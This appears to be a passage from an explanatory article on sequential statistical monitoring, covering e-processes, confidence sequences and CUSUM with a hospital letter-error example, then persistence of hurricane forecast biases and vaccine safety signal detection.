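A betting example shows why the threshold works. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes it on each letter in turn, at odds that are fair if the rate is 2%. The expected multiplier is then 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1, so the gambler expects to break even. If the rate is below 2%, the gambler expects to lose. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the rate exceeded 2%.

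Such a fortune is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, if the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often it can grow large:

$$P(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha$$

With α at 5%, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the rate never exceeds 2%. Staff can check the evidence after every letter, stop for any reason, or continue past a planned end date. Researchers have also built e-processes to check the calibration of weather forecasts.

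The freedom to test repeatedly weakens the evidence from any one sample. If the hospital had planned a single test after exactly 60 letters, five flags would have given a p-value of 0.007. The reciprocal of the e-process's value gives a larger p-value, about 0.04, but it remains valid however often staff looked.

Some of the lost strength comes from overshoot. If the evidence stands at 10, the next flag raises it to 30, but the alarm sounds at 20, so the excess is wasted. Fischer and Ramdas recover part of it by counting that flag as a multiplier of only 2, which lets a clean letter reduce the evidence by 2% instead of 4% while keeping the expected multiplier at 1. Their version never alarms later than the original.

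Betting on 6% is the best choice only if the true rate is near 6%. If the hospital has no particular rate in mind, it can split the stake, for example by putting half on 6% and half on 10%. Each flag multiplies the stake on 10% by 5, and each clean letter multiplies it by 0.918. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain that the average of the two fortunes is also an e-process, provided that the hospital fixes the shares before it sees the data. In the example, the average after 60 letters is about 27.

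The waiting time depends on how fast the logarithm of the evidence grows on average. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) shows when one test can achieve the shortest possible average wait for every alternative. For independent cases and a small permitted false-alarm chance α, that wait is about $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the best achievable growth rate. Lowering α from 5% to 1% therefore lengthens the wait by only about half.

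### Confidence sequences

An alarm shows that the rate has exceeded 2%, but not by how much. A confidence sequence gives an interval for the rate after each case, with a stated probability that every interval in the series contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only at a single sample size fixed in advance.

To build the sequence, the hospital runs a separate e-process against every possible rate θ. After $n$ letters with $k$ flags, it could predict that the next letter will be flagged with probability $q = (k+1)/(n+2)$. The evidence against θ then changes by

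$$M^\theta_{t} = M^\theta_{t-1} \times \begin{cases} q/\theta & \text{if the letter is flagged} \\ (1-q)/(1-\theta) & \text{if it is clean} \end{cases}$$

The 95% interval contains every rate θ against which the evidence is still below 20. Five flags in 60 letters give an interval from about 1.2% to 25%, compared with 2.8% to 18% for an ordinary interval. The wider interval includes 2%, although the bet on 6% led to rejecting it. The interval method spreads its stake over all rates from 0 to 100%, so its evidence against 2% is only about 3.

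The intervals are also useful when no alarm sounds. With one flag in 60 letters, the bet on 6% has lost three-quarters of its stake, but the confidence sequence still allows a rate of up to about 15%. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, recommend reporting such an upper bound instead of testing whether an effect is below a margin chosen as negligible. The bound is more informative than "no alarm" because a manager can consider how much harm faulty letters would do at a rate of 15%.

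### When the fault starts late

An e-process becomes slow to detect a fault after a long period of good performance. If the rate is exactly 2%, the evidence typically falls below 1/10,000 after 500 letters. If the rate then rose to 6%, it would take about 350 letters just to bring the evidence back to 1.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by refusing to let the evidence fall far below its starting value. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write its update as

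$$M_n = \frac{p_1(X_n)}{p_0(X_n)} \times \max(M_{n-1},\, 1)$$

where the fraction is the same multiplier as before, 3 or 0.959. Whenever the evidence drops below 1, the next letter starts again from 1. CUSUM thus keeps the strongest evidence over all possible dates on which the fault could have begun. A variant, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up the evidence for all those dates by replacing $\max(M_{n-1}, 1)$ with $M_{n-1} + 1$.

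Because CUSUM keeps restarting, it will eventually alarm even if nothing changes. Its usual measure of reliability is therefore the average run length, the average number of cases before the first false alarm. Approximate calculations for the letters, with a threshold of 20 in both columns, give:

| True rate from the first letter | E-process | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | under 5% chance of ever alarming | false alarm after 1,300 letters on average |
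| 5% | alarm after 220 letters on average | alarm after 130 letters on average |
| 6% | alarm after 130 letters on average | alarm after 90 letters on average |

CUSUM is faster, but at 2,000 letters a year its chance of a false alarm within the first year is almost 80%.

### Ever alarming falsely, or how often on average

The two columns of the table give different guarantees. One limits the chance that the monitor will ever raise a false alarm. The other sets a minimum average run length, which allows any number of false alarms as long as they are far enough apart on average. An alarm is therefore much stronger evidence under the first guarantee, though the second may suit a hospital that can check each alarm easily.

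A test's false alarm probability is easy to confuse with a detector's average run length, the average number of cases before a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas turn a sequential test into a detector by starting a fresh test at every case. If each test has a 5% chance of ever alarming falsely, the average run length is only guaranteed to be at least 1/0.05, or 20 cases. The actual average can be far longer, as with the letters, but the hospital has to calculate it for its own setting.

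*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to find where a language model's output stops being faithful to its source. It reports the average number of faithful tokens before a false alarm, and treats 100 as a standard setting. If false alarms arrived at a steady rate, 99% of faithful 500-token answers would contain at least one at that setting. Letting most faithful answers pass without an alarm requires a much higher average.

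A monitor can also have a long average run length but often raise false alarms early. One that alarms on the first letter half the time, and otherwise on the 2,000th, has an average run length of about 1,000. Ramdas shows that controlling this average alone is too weak to determine which changes are detectable, and adds the condition that the chance of a false alarm within $n$ cases be at most $n/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the guaranteed average. If $\gamma$ is 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 50 letters is at most 5%.

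A monitor can watch for late faults and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) divides a total stake of 1 among all possible starting dates, with smaller stakes for later dates. The extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs, so in theory it becomes negligible as the false-alarm limit tightens. In a small deployment, however, the delay is substantial. If a fault begins at the thousandth letter, the paper's suggested stakes would add several hundred letters to the wait before it is detected.

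Their detector also works without a known baseline, by comparing later data with earlier data. Used this way, it cannot detect a fault present from the start, and neither can a control chart whose limits are set from a model's first months.

### An alarm caused by one winter

So far the rate has either stayed constant or risen permanently after a change. Suppose instead that it is 5% in winter, when many patients have complicated drug records, and 1% in the other three seasons. If each season has the same number of letters, the yearly average is 2%, as in the trials.

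The hospital starts an e-process on the first day of winter. Each letter now raises the logarithm of the evidence by an average of

$$0.05 \times \ln 3 + 0.95 \times \ln 0.959 \approx 0.0153$$

Reaching 20 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm is expected after about 195 letters. Allowing for overshoot raises this to about 220. With 500 letters in a season, the monitor will probably raise an alarm before spring.

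The alarm is correct, because the hypothesis was that the rate never exceeds 2% and it did so all winter. But the alarm does not establish that the model has got worse permanently, or even that its yearly average has risen. Evidence from one winter, however strong, cannot separate a persistent bias from a conditional bias or a one-off regime effect.

The starting date also affects the result. If the hospital starts the e-process in spring, three quiet seasons reduce the evidence almost to zero, and the winter is too short to restore it. CUSUM would still alarm about 130 letters into the winter, on average.

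### Which hypothesis should the hospital test?

A sequential test is only as informative as the hypothesis that it rejects. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, distinguish a strong hypothesis, such as "forecaster A is at least as good as B on every occasion", from a weak one, which makes the same claim only on average. Rejecting the strong hypothesis shows merely that B was better at some point, which is seldom surprising. The same distinction applies to the letters, and the hospital has at least four hypotheses to choose from:

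| Hypothesis | What a rejection shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is never above 2% | It exceeded 2% at some point | Whether it still does or will again |
| The average since monitoring began is never above 2% | The average up to some date exceeded 2% | Whether a full year's average does |
| The winter rate is never above its usual level | This winter was worse than the winter baseline | Whether later winters will be |
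| Each season's error is no more likely to be positive than negative | Positive errors keep recurring across seasons | How large the bias is |

Podkopaev and Ramdas test the second hypothesis. They define the running risk as the average expected loss over all cases so far,

$$R^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} E[\ell_i]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on case $i$, such as 1 for a flagged letter and 0 for a clean one. The monitor alarms when a lower confidence limit for the running risk exceeds an upper limit for the risk before deployment plus a tolerance. This ignores harmless changes in the inputs, and brief deviations matter less as the record grows. In one of their simulations, 1,000 cases from before deployment left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points, on top of a tolerance of 5. The monitor could therefore detect only large increases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of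 Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes up the same problem for deployments with few confirmed outcomes.

A running average still depends on when monitoring starts, even for the same model with the same yearly pattern. If monitoring of the letters begins in winter, the running risk is 5% at the end of the season and falls to 2% only by the end of autumn. An early alarm would be correct because the running risk violates the hypothesis, even though the yearly average is normal. If monitoring begins in spring, the running risk stays at 1% until winter and rises to exactly 2% by the end of the year, so the hypothesis is true throughout.

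A regime-specific baseline avoids this by comparing winter only with earlier winters. If the usual winter rate is 5% and the hospital wants to detect a rate of 10%, each flag multiplies the evidence by 2 and each clean letter multiplies it by 0.947. In an ordinary winter the evidence shrinks, so the known winter problem no longer causes alarms. The hospital has to record that problem separately, because it is already included in the 5% baseline.

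The baseline is the weak point. If winter rates vary around 5%, the hypothesis "never above 5%" is false in about half of all winters, even if nothing new is wrong. The hospital needs a limit near the top of the prediction interval for a new winter, and that interval is wide after only three or four winters.

### Betting on seasons instead of cases

To test whether a bias persists across regimes, the hospital must count each regime once. Suppose it suspects its length-of-stay forecasts are too long in every season. Before each new season, it bets its whole stake that the season's average error will be positive. If the error is no more likely to be positive than negative, given the previous seasons, a fair bet doubles the stake when it wins and loses it all otherwise.

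Four matching seasons give $2^4 = 16$, which is below the threshold of 20, and a fifth raises this to $2^5 = 32$, which passes it. A single bad winter can only double the evidence, however many patients it contains, so it cannot trigger the alarm by itself. The sign test for recurring winter errors also needs five seasons, and here too the season that first raised the suspicion does not count.

Five consecutive quarters take only 15 months, but they include at most two winters. They can support a claim about seasons in general, but a claim that the error returns every winter needs data from five winters.

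If the hospital stakes everything each time, one contrary season reduces the evidence to zero, and no later seasons can raise it again. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it. If the hospital stakes 80% each time, a matching season multiplies the evidence by 1.8 and a contrary one by 0.2. An unbroken run then needs six seasons to reach 20, but eight matches and one miss are also enough. If the hospital does not know the direction in advance, it can put half its starting stake on positive errors and half on negative ones. It then needs six matching seasons to reach 20, even with all-in bets.

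Betting only on the sign of each error ignores its size. A t-test on season averages uses the sizes and can need fewer seasons when the bias is large, but it relies on the averages being normally distributed and the number of seasons being set in advance.

Some change detectors model temporary deviations directly. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) is about detecting a critical change, such as a fault in a motor bearing, while ignoring another change that does not matter. The arrival of winter could be the change to ignore, if the hospital already knows how winter alters the data. Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, study a process that passes through temporary phases of unknown length before settling into a persistent new state. Their method raises an alarm efficiently under these assumptions,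 but it does not test whether the new state is persistent.

### What autocorrelation breaks

The bet on letters is fair only if the chance of a flag is at most 2% given everything that has happened so far. An overall rate of 2% isn't enough. Suppose faults in the medication database each spoil three consecutive letters but are rare enough that the long-run rate is still 2%. One fault multiplies the evidence by 27, so a fault within the first few letters is enough to raise an alarm. The chance of an alarm over the life of the monitor is then roughly 24% instead of at most 5%.

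Ville's inequality still holds in this example, but the hypothesis is false, because after the first bad letter the chance of another is far above 2%. Reading the alarm as evidence about the long-run rate would be a mistake. As with other bursts of failures, the hospital could count each fault once or use a method that allows for dependence.

The available methods make different assumptions:

- Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the risk to drift over time, but their running-risk guarantee still requires independent cases. Some of the confidence limits they tested also need a constant average, so they are unsuitable for drifting data.
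- Fan and colleagues, who subtract from each value the part that earlier ones predict, set the alarm threshold by simulation, for instance so that the false-alarm rate over a chosen number of cases is 5%.
- Saha and Ramdas provide a detector for sequences in which each result depends on the one before. For the letters, its hypothesis would be that the chances of a flag after a flagged letter and after a clean one both stay the same.
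- Choe and Ramdas assume only that the scores have known limits. Their confidence sequence follows the average difference between two forecasters, whatever pattern the outcomes take.

Choe and Ramdas applied their method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the ten-thousandth game, it showed that betting odds had forecast the results better than the website FiveThirtyEight, on average over the games played so far. The method remains valid when games are dependent because their shared influences count as part of that average. It does not estimate what would happen in seasons with different influences.

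Shin and colleagues also avoid assuming independence. They monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's score margins over eight seasons for a rise in the average from −1 point or less to more than +1. They set their detector's threshold to guarantee an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had rejoined the team. The timing fits the explanation that his return improved the team, but they could not tell from the margins alone whether the improvement would outlast his stay.

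Dependence between whole seasons is harder to handle because there are so few of them. Suppose the length-of-stay model has no lasting bias, but slow changes in hospital practice give each season a 70% chance of repeating the sign of the last one. The chance of five positive seasons in a row is then 0.5 × 0.7⁴, or 12%, compared with 3% for independent seasons. The all-in bet would raise a false alarm about four times as often in its first five seasons, and the hospital would need many more seasons to detect the dependence.

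## Which errors in hurricane and weather forecasts last?

Unlike the hospital, hurricane forecasters have a public record of their errors over many seasons. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the position and peak wind of each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, up to 120 hours ahead, using many computer models as guidance. After each season, its forecasters compare the forecasts with the storms' reconstructed paths and publish the average errors, so a lasting error should appear in the reports year after year.

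### Track errors that change direction

Track forecasts have a northward bias if the forecast positions are, on average, north of the true ones. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) gives a five-day bias of 62 nautical miles (115 km) to the south-southwest for the 2024 Atlantic season. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives one of 120 nautical miles to the east-northeast for the following season, a large share of that year's average five-day error of 162 nautical miles. In the eastern Pacific, the bias was north-northwestward in 2024 and southward in 2025.

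The pattern was no steadier in earlier seasons. The table adds the five-day biases from Cangialosi's *Forecast Verification Report 2022 Hurricane Season* (2023) and the National Hurricane Center's *Verification 2021* and *Verification 2020*.

| Season | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | south | south to southeast |
| 2021 | northeast | south to southwest |
| 2022 | southwest, 58 nautical miles | east-southeast, 49 nautical miles |
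| 2024 | south-southwest, 62 nautical miles | north-northwest |
| 2025 | east-northeast, 120 nautical miles | south, 33 nautical miles |

Suppose the forecasters had treated the 2022 Atlantic bias as lasting and shifted every later five-day forecast by 58 nautical miles in the opposite direction. This would have cut the 2024 bias from 62 nautical miles to 19. If they had then updated the correction to match the 2024 bias, the 2025 bias would have grown from 120 nautical miles to 169.

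Averaging several seasons makes the bias look small. The Atlantic bias for 2020–24 was only 11 nautical miles because errors in different directions cancelled. Without 2022 and 2024, it was about 33 nautical miles to the northeast. Even multi-year averages can change direction. The National Hurricane Center found that biases in its own forecasts and three leading models were generally southward or southeastward over 2018–20 but generally westward over 2019–21, although the two periods share two seasons.

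The bias in the eastern Pacific forecasts had a southward component in four of the five seasons in the table. If north and south were equally likely each season, at least four of the five would agree 38% of the time. Some individual models show longer runs. For example, ECMWF's physics-based model had a southward component in its Atlantic bias in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Three seasons would agree by chance one time in four, and the reports cover about ten models, so some such run is likely even if no model has a lasting bias.

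### How many tests are in 240 forecasts?

The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts for 13 storms in 2025, but only 64 could be checked at five days because many storms do not last that long. Two five-day forecasts issued six hours apart overlap by 114 hours. If the models incorrectly simulate the winds that steer a storm, successive forecasts will probably place it on the same side of its actual path.

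The design effect gives a rough idea of how much this reduces the effective sample size. If the 13 storms had equal numbers of forecasts, and the errors of any two forecasts for the same storm had a correlation of 0.5, the 240 forecasts would carry as much information as about 25 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they would carry only as much information as 13.

At five days the real numbers are smaller and less even. In 2022, all 56 of the five-day forecasts that Cangialosi could check came from six storms:

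| Storm | Forecasts checked at five days | Average error (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona | 18 | 70 |
| Earl | 11 | 253 |
| Ian | 11 | 142 |
| Danielle | 9 | 58 |
| Bonnie | 5 | 92 |
| Gaston | 2 | 243 |

The season's average error was 126 nautical miles, but it would have been 95 without Earl. In 2023 the average rose to 250 nautical miles, which NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, attributes largely to one storm, Philippe.

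Storms in the same season also share large-scale winds and sea temperatures, so even 13 storms are not 13 independent tests of whether a bias lasts, and the relevant sample size is again the number of seasons.

### A hard season or a worse forecaster?

Average errors also rise when storms are hard to predict. To allow for this, the NHC compares its forecasts with simple statistical models that use only a storm's recent behaviour and the history of similar storms. Skill is the percentage by which the official error is smaller than the baseline model's error.

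In 2025, five-day forecasts of peak wind in the Atlantic had an average error of 20.4 knots (a knot is 1.85 km/h), 50% above the average for 2020–24. But the baseline model's error was 90% above its own average, so skill rose from 32% to 46%. The larger errors therefore came from a difficult season, not worse forecasting. In the eastern Pacific, where storms were mostly easier to predict, the same forecasters' wind errors were below average.

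This works less well for long-range track forecasts. In an unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009, described by Cangialosi and colleagues, the baseline model's error explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% at five days. The NHC also considers the baseline less useful for judging forecasts of a single storm.

### An underforecast that kept its sign

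Official forecasts of rapid intensification have erred in the same direction for much longer. Rapid intensification is a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's peak wind within 24 hours. Cangialosi and Martinez report that official forecasts for these events were 26 knots too low on average in 2010–14 and 16 knots too low in 2020–24.

The constant sign is weaker evidence of a flaw than it appears, because the sample includes only storms that did intensify rapidly. Suppose a storm has a 20% chance of strengthening by 40 knots and an 80% chance of strengthening by 5. A forecaster who knows these odds exactly and predicts the average outcome will forecast a rise of 12 knots. That forecast is 28 knots too low when the storm intensifies rapidly and 7 knots too high when it doesn't, so the errors cancel over many storms. A sample of only the rapid cases would show a large low bias every season,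 even if the forecaster knew the odds exactly.

The record for all Atlantic storms fits this explanation. In 2020–24, the average bias of the official wind forecasts was no more than half a knot at any range up to four days. The fall from 26 knots to 16 is more informative than the sign, because the storms were selected in the same way in both periods. It suggests that forecasters got better at recognising which storms would intensify, although a different mix of storms could also have contributed.

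A fair test of bias would choose cases by what forecasters knew beforehand, such as storms over warm water with little wind shear, rather than by their outcomes. A hospital makes the mistake of choosing by outcome when it checks its triage model only on patients who ended up in intensive care. Even a perfectly calibrated model will have given most of those patients a risk far below 100%, so it will appear to underestimate risk.

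### When a leading model falls behind

The Global Forecast System (GFS) is the main global weather model of the US National Weather Service. Cangialosi and Martinez name it the best individual model for Atlantic tracks at four and five days in 2024. Their own figures support this at five days, but at four days the ECMWF model had a smaller error, 108 nautical miles compared with 115. In 2025 the GFS was the worst of the listed models at both ranges. The table compares the models' five-day errors, in nautical miles:

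| Model | Atlantic 2024 | Atlantic 2025 | Eastern Pacific 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 158 | 362 | 159 |
| Average of the GFS ensemble | 153 | 192 | 165 |
| ECMWF | 164 | 175 | 136 |
| Statistical baseline | 389 | 429 | 404 |

All models in a column forecast the same storms at the same times, so the comparisons are paired. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the 2025 storms were harder for every model. Relative to the baseline, ECMWF's skill stayed just under 60%, while the GFS's fell from 59% to 16%.

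A fault that affected the GFS everywhere is also unlikely, because in the eastern Pacific that year it had a smaller five-day error than every other physics-based model listed except ECMWF. Whatever went wrong in the main run also had much less effect on the average of the GFS ensemble, a set of runs from slightly different starting conditions. Averaging several runs usually reduces error, but the five-day improvement over the main run was only 5 nautical miles in 2024, compared with 170 in the Atlantic in 2025.

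The remaining explanations are either a bias that appears only in certain Atlantic weather patterns or a few very bad forecasts for one or two storms. The 59 five-day forecasts in the 2025 comparison are not enough to tell which is right. The five-day Atlantic ranking has also changed before, with the GFS beating ECMWF in 2021 and 2024 and losing to it in 2022 and 2025.

Google DeepMind's AI model entered the comparison in 2025, the first year that the NHC used AI models in its operations. At two to four days ahead, the average of its ensemble had smaller track errors than the official forecasts in both oceans. At five days, its error was 173 nautical miles in the Atlantic, slightly worse than the official 169, and 87 in the eastern Pacific, clearly better than the official 112. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the model was not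 yet available.

A lead in two oceans is stronger evidence than a lead in one, but a single season cannot show how the lead varies from year to year. Forecasters can also see the AI model's output, and if they follow it more closely, its lead over the official forecasts will shrink even if the model stays the same.

### Counting wins as a random walk

One very large error can dominate an average, as Earl did in 2022. DelSole and Tippett, in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, propose a test that ignores the size of errors. Each time forecast A is closer to the truth than forecast B, a running count goes up by one, and each time B is closer it goes down by one. If A wins $K$ of $N$ comparisons, the count ends at

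$$d_N = K - (N-K) = 2K - N$$

If two forecasts are equally good and the comparisons are independent, each comparison is like the toss of a fair coin. After $N$ comparisons, wins minus losses will be within about $2\sqrt{N}$ of zero 95% of the time. For 100 comparisons the limits are ±20, which means 60 wins and 40 losses or the reverse.

For hurricanes, each storm could count as one comparison. DeepMind's model missed two of the 13 Atlantic storms in 2025, which leaves at most 11. It would have to win at least 10 of them to reject equal skill at the 5% level. Counting every six-hourly forecast separately would make the result look much more conclusive, because a model that is ahead during a storm tends to stay ahead until it ends.

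DelSole and Tippett applied the test to monthly forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, made about two and a half months ahead. One US model, CFSv2, had a known shift in its average error after October 1998, when new satellite data entered the system that supplied its starting conditions. The researchers corrected every model for its average error in 1982–98, then compared the forecasts from 1999 on. Within a few years, CFSv2 had fallen below the limits against every other model. When they started the walks in 1982 instead, the slope changed visibly around 2000, so an analyst who knew nothing about the satellite data could still have seen roughly when the problem began.

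A second comparison used a correction based on 1999–2010 and tested it on 2011–14. CFSv2 no longer stood out. The error after 1998 lasted long enough that a correction from one set of years worked in later ones, which is better evidence of persistence than a low p-value from either period alone.

The test also found flaws within single models. The runs in a forecast ensemble should usually be equally good, but one run of the CCSM3 model was significantly worse than the rest. For each calendar month, that run began with the same state of the atmosphere, land and ice every year. DelSole and Tippett suggest that this state may have had a large bias, which would have recurred each year.

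The limits assume independent comparisons, but El Niño forecast errors can remain correlated for more than 12 months. DelSole and Tippett tried several corrections, found that the conclusions depended on the correction used, and recommend leaving the test uncorrected. A rejection then means only that the wins did not behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. They argue that this is still useful, because if A has been winning and wins tend to persist, A is the better choice for the next forecast. But the lack of a correction seriously limits what the test can show about lasting bias, since a run of wins may reflect one long El Niño.

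The limits also apply only to a single check at an $N$ chosen in advance. An analyst who checks the walk repeatedly and stops when it first crosses a limit will raise too many false alarms, as with any repeated test.

### Biases with a known cause

Knowing what causes an error can make up for having few seasons of data, because it shows where else the error should appear. Global models divide the atmosphere into larger boxes than regional hurricane models do. A hurricane's strongest winds form a narrow ring around its eye, and large boxes smooth that ring out. If this smoothing causes the error, global models should underestimate the winds of strong storms every season, and regional models should underestimate them less.

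The NHC's record matches both predictions. ECMWF's three-day forecasts of Atlantic peak winds were 16 knots too low on average in 2022 and 13.5 knots too low in 2024. The GFS forecasts were 6 and 12 knots too low in those years. Forecasts from HWRF, a regional hurricane model, were 1 knot too high in 2022 and 4 knots too low in 2024. The two global models also had large low biases in 2020 and 2021. Four seasons with the same sign are one short of the five needed for significance in a one-sided sign test, but the difference between the global and regional models on the same storms provides evidence that would otherwise have to come from more seasons.

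ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, also forecasts storms that are too weak, and forecasters attribute this to its coarse training data. A model trained on smoothed hurricanes will reproduce them. If the forecasters are right, the bias will be worst for small, intense storms, will appear in every ocean, and will shrink if developers retrain the model on finer data. Forecasters can check all three predictions without waiting for another season.

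Chance is easier to exclude in climate modelling, where researchers can simulate the same years repeatedly. In AIMIP, an intercomparison of AI climate models, the bias was larger than the spread between runs, so differences in starting conditions do not explain it. But the runs all cover the same historical period, so their agreement does not show that the bias would be the same in a different climate.

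### Betting on the seven-day outlooks

The NHC also estimates the chance that an area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within seven days. If the forecasts are well calibrated, 30% of the areas given a 30% chance will develop. In both oceans, cyclones formed more often than forecast for at least some of the stated chances in 2024, in 2025 and in the combined figures for 2023–25. This low bias has been much steadier than the track biases, but the record is short because the outlook covered only five days until 2023. For 2022, Cangialosi found no significant bias in the five-day outlooks for the Atlantic and a slight low bias in those for the eastern Pacific.

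An e-process can test calibration as the outcomes arrive. Suppose an analyst suspects that areas given a 30% chance of developing actually develop 40% of the time. The analyst multiplies the evidence by 0.4/0.3, or 1.33, for each area that develops and by 0.6/0.7, or 0.86, for each one that does not.

The NHC issues an outlook every six hours, so a disturbance that keeps a 30% chance for five days and then develops produces 20 successful forecasts. Counting each as a separate bet would multiply the evidence by 1.33²⁰, or about 315, far above the usual threshold of 20. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, a single such disturbance would cause this false alarm 30% of the time. The bets are not fair because the analyst places the later ones before the first is settled, and all 20 depend on the same outcome.

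Placing one bet per disturbance solves the problem, but the evidence then grows slowly. If the true rate is 40% for disturbances with a stated chance of 30%, reaching the threshold takes about 130 of them, which would probably take several seasons. Combining bets across all the stated chances and both oceans would shorten the wait.

### Correcting lasting and changing errors

The forecasts may still have a lasting flaw even though their track biases change, because a single flaw can produce errors in different compass directions. Suppose a model always moves storms too slowly. In the deep tropics, where hurricanes usually travel west, its forecast positions will be too far east. Farther north, where many hurricanes turn northeast, they will be too far southwest. The season's average bias therefore depends on where the storms went.

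NHC forecasters have noticed several errors of this kind. In *Model and NHC Forecast Biases, Past and Present*, Blake, Cangialosi and colleagues (2024) list model forecasts that are too slow in the deep tropics, too far right in the southwestern Gulf of Mexico and too far left in the northern part of the eastern Pacific. These biases are conditional, so a basin-wide average can hide them. Forecasters formed these impressions over years and remember striking failures, so Blake and colleagues set out to check whether the biases still held in recent seasons.

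Xiong and colleagues correct the persistent and weather-dependent errors of the Aurora model separately because the two need different corrections. An average of past errors at one place can remove the persistent part. The correction for the weather-dependent part has to change with the weather, and estimating it requires enough past cases of each weather pattern.

Hurricane forecasting offers a practical check on how much of the models' error lasts. The NHC uses several consensus forecasts, which combine the tracks of different models. One, called TVCA, is a plain average. Another, HCCA, weights the models by past performance and tries to remove their past biases. If those patterns persist, HCCA should do better. The table gives their Atlantic track errors in nautical miles:

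| Season | One day ahead: HCCA | One day ahead: TVCA | Five days ahead: HCCA | Five days ahead: TVCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 27.8 | 29.7 | 120 | 118 |
| 2024 | 26.9 | 27.7 | 136 | 140 |
| 2025 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 162 | 190 |

HCCA did better than the plain average at one day ahead in all three seasons. It also did better at five days in 2024 and 2025, but the plain average was slightly better at the longer ranges over 2023–25, which suggests that HCCA did poorly in 2023. HCCA also did less well at five days in 2021. The comparison is imperfect because the two forecasts do not combine exactly the same models. Still, past errors seem to be a more dependable guide to the next season's one-day forecasts than to its five-day forecasts, which the season's own weather has longer to affect.

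## Why do some vaccine and drug safety signals fade?

Vaccine-safety researchers also have to judge from a few months of data whether an unexpected result will last. They look for side effects too rare for clinical trials to detect. When cases exceed the expected number by enough, the monitoring system raises a signal, a statistical alert that calls for investigation but does not by itself show harm. In *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Suling and Pigeot (2012) describe how researchers set aside signals that are already well documented or medically implausible, then either watch the rest over time or test them in a separate study. Some signals grow stronger as data accumulate, while others fade within weeks.

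### From an expected count to a signal

Monitoring starts with the number of cases that would occur if the vaccine had no effect. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, calculate it as

$$\mu = \text{time at risk} \times \text{background rate} \times \text{share of cases already recorded}$$

Suppose 100,000 people receive a vaccine, and researchers follow each of them for 21 days. If an illness normally affects 174 people per 100,000 a year, about 10 cases should occur in that time. If a fifth of the records have not yet arrived, the researchers should expect to see only 8.

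Wald's sequential test compares the observed count, $c$, with the expected count, μ, and requires researchers to choose in advance which increase in risk to look for. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that this choice could reverse the conclusion. For a relative risk $R$, the logarithm of Wald's likelihood ratio is $c\ln R - (R-1)\mu$. With 100 expected cases and 120 observed ones, it is +1.9 for a 20% increase in risk and −16.8 for a doubling. A test for doubled risk would favour "no increase", even though the best estimate is an increase of 20%.

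The maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, avoids the choice by using the relative risk that fits the data best, $c/\mu$. Substituting this for $R$ gives

$$\text{LLR} = \mu - c + c\ln(c/\mu)$$

when $c$ is above μ, and zero otherwise. Because the test picks the best-fitting risk after seeing the data, it needs a higher threshold than the ln 20, or 3.0, of a bet fixed beforehand. The threshold also depends on when monitoring will end, and is about 3.6 if it ends at 20 expected cases.

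With 10 expected cases and 19 observed, the statistic is 10 − 19 + 19 ln 1.9 = 3.2, which is below the threshold. A 20th case raises it to 3.9 and triggers a signal.

### When the data change after the test

Researchers can also control false alarms through alpha spending. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example with two tests and a total false-alarm probability of 5%, of which the first test may use 2.5%. The example compares the 28 days after vaccination with the following 56 days, so if the vaccine is harmless, each case has a one-in-three chance of falling in the first period.

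If four cases have occurred by the first test, a signal requires all four to fall in the first period, which has a (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%, probability of happening by chance. The unused part of the false-alarm allowance carries over to the second test. If three more cases have occurred by then, a signal requires at least five of the seven to fall in the first period, and the total false-alarm probability across both tests is 4.9%.

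These calculations assume that old data never change, but a doctor may revise a diagnosis, or an audit may remove it. Suppose all four early cases seemed to fall in the first period, and the monitor raised a signal. If a later check moves one case to the second period, only three of the four remain in the first. With a harmless vaccine, at least three of four cases would fall there 11% of the time. Some researchers freeze the data even after discovering errors, and others restart the spending plan as though they had never tested. Silva and Maro consider neither approach satisfactory.

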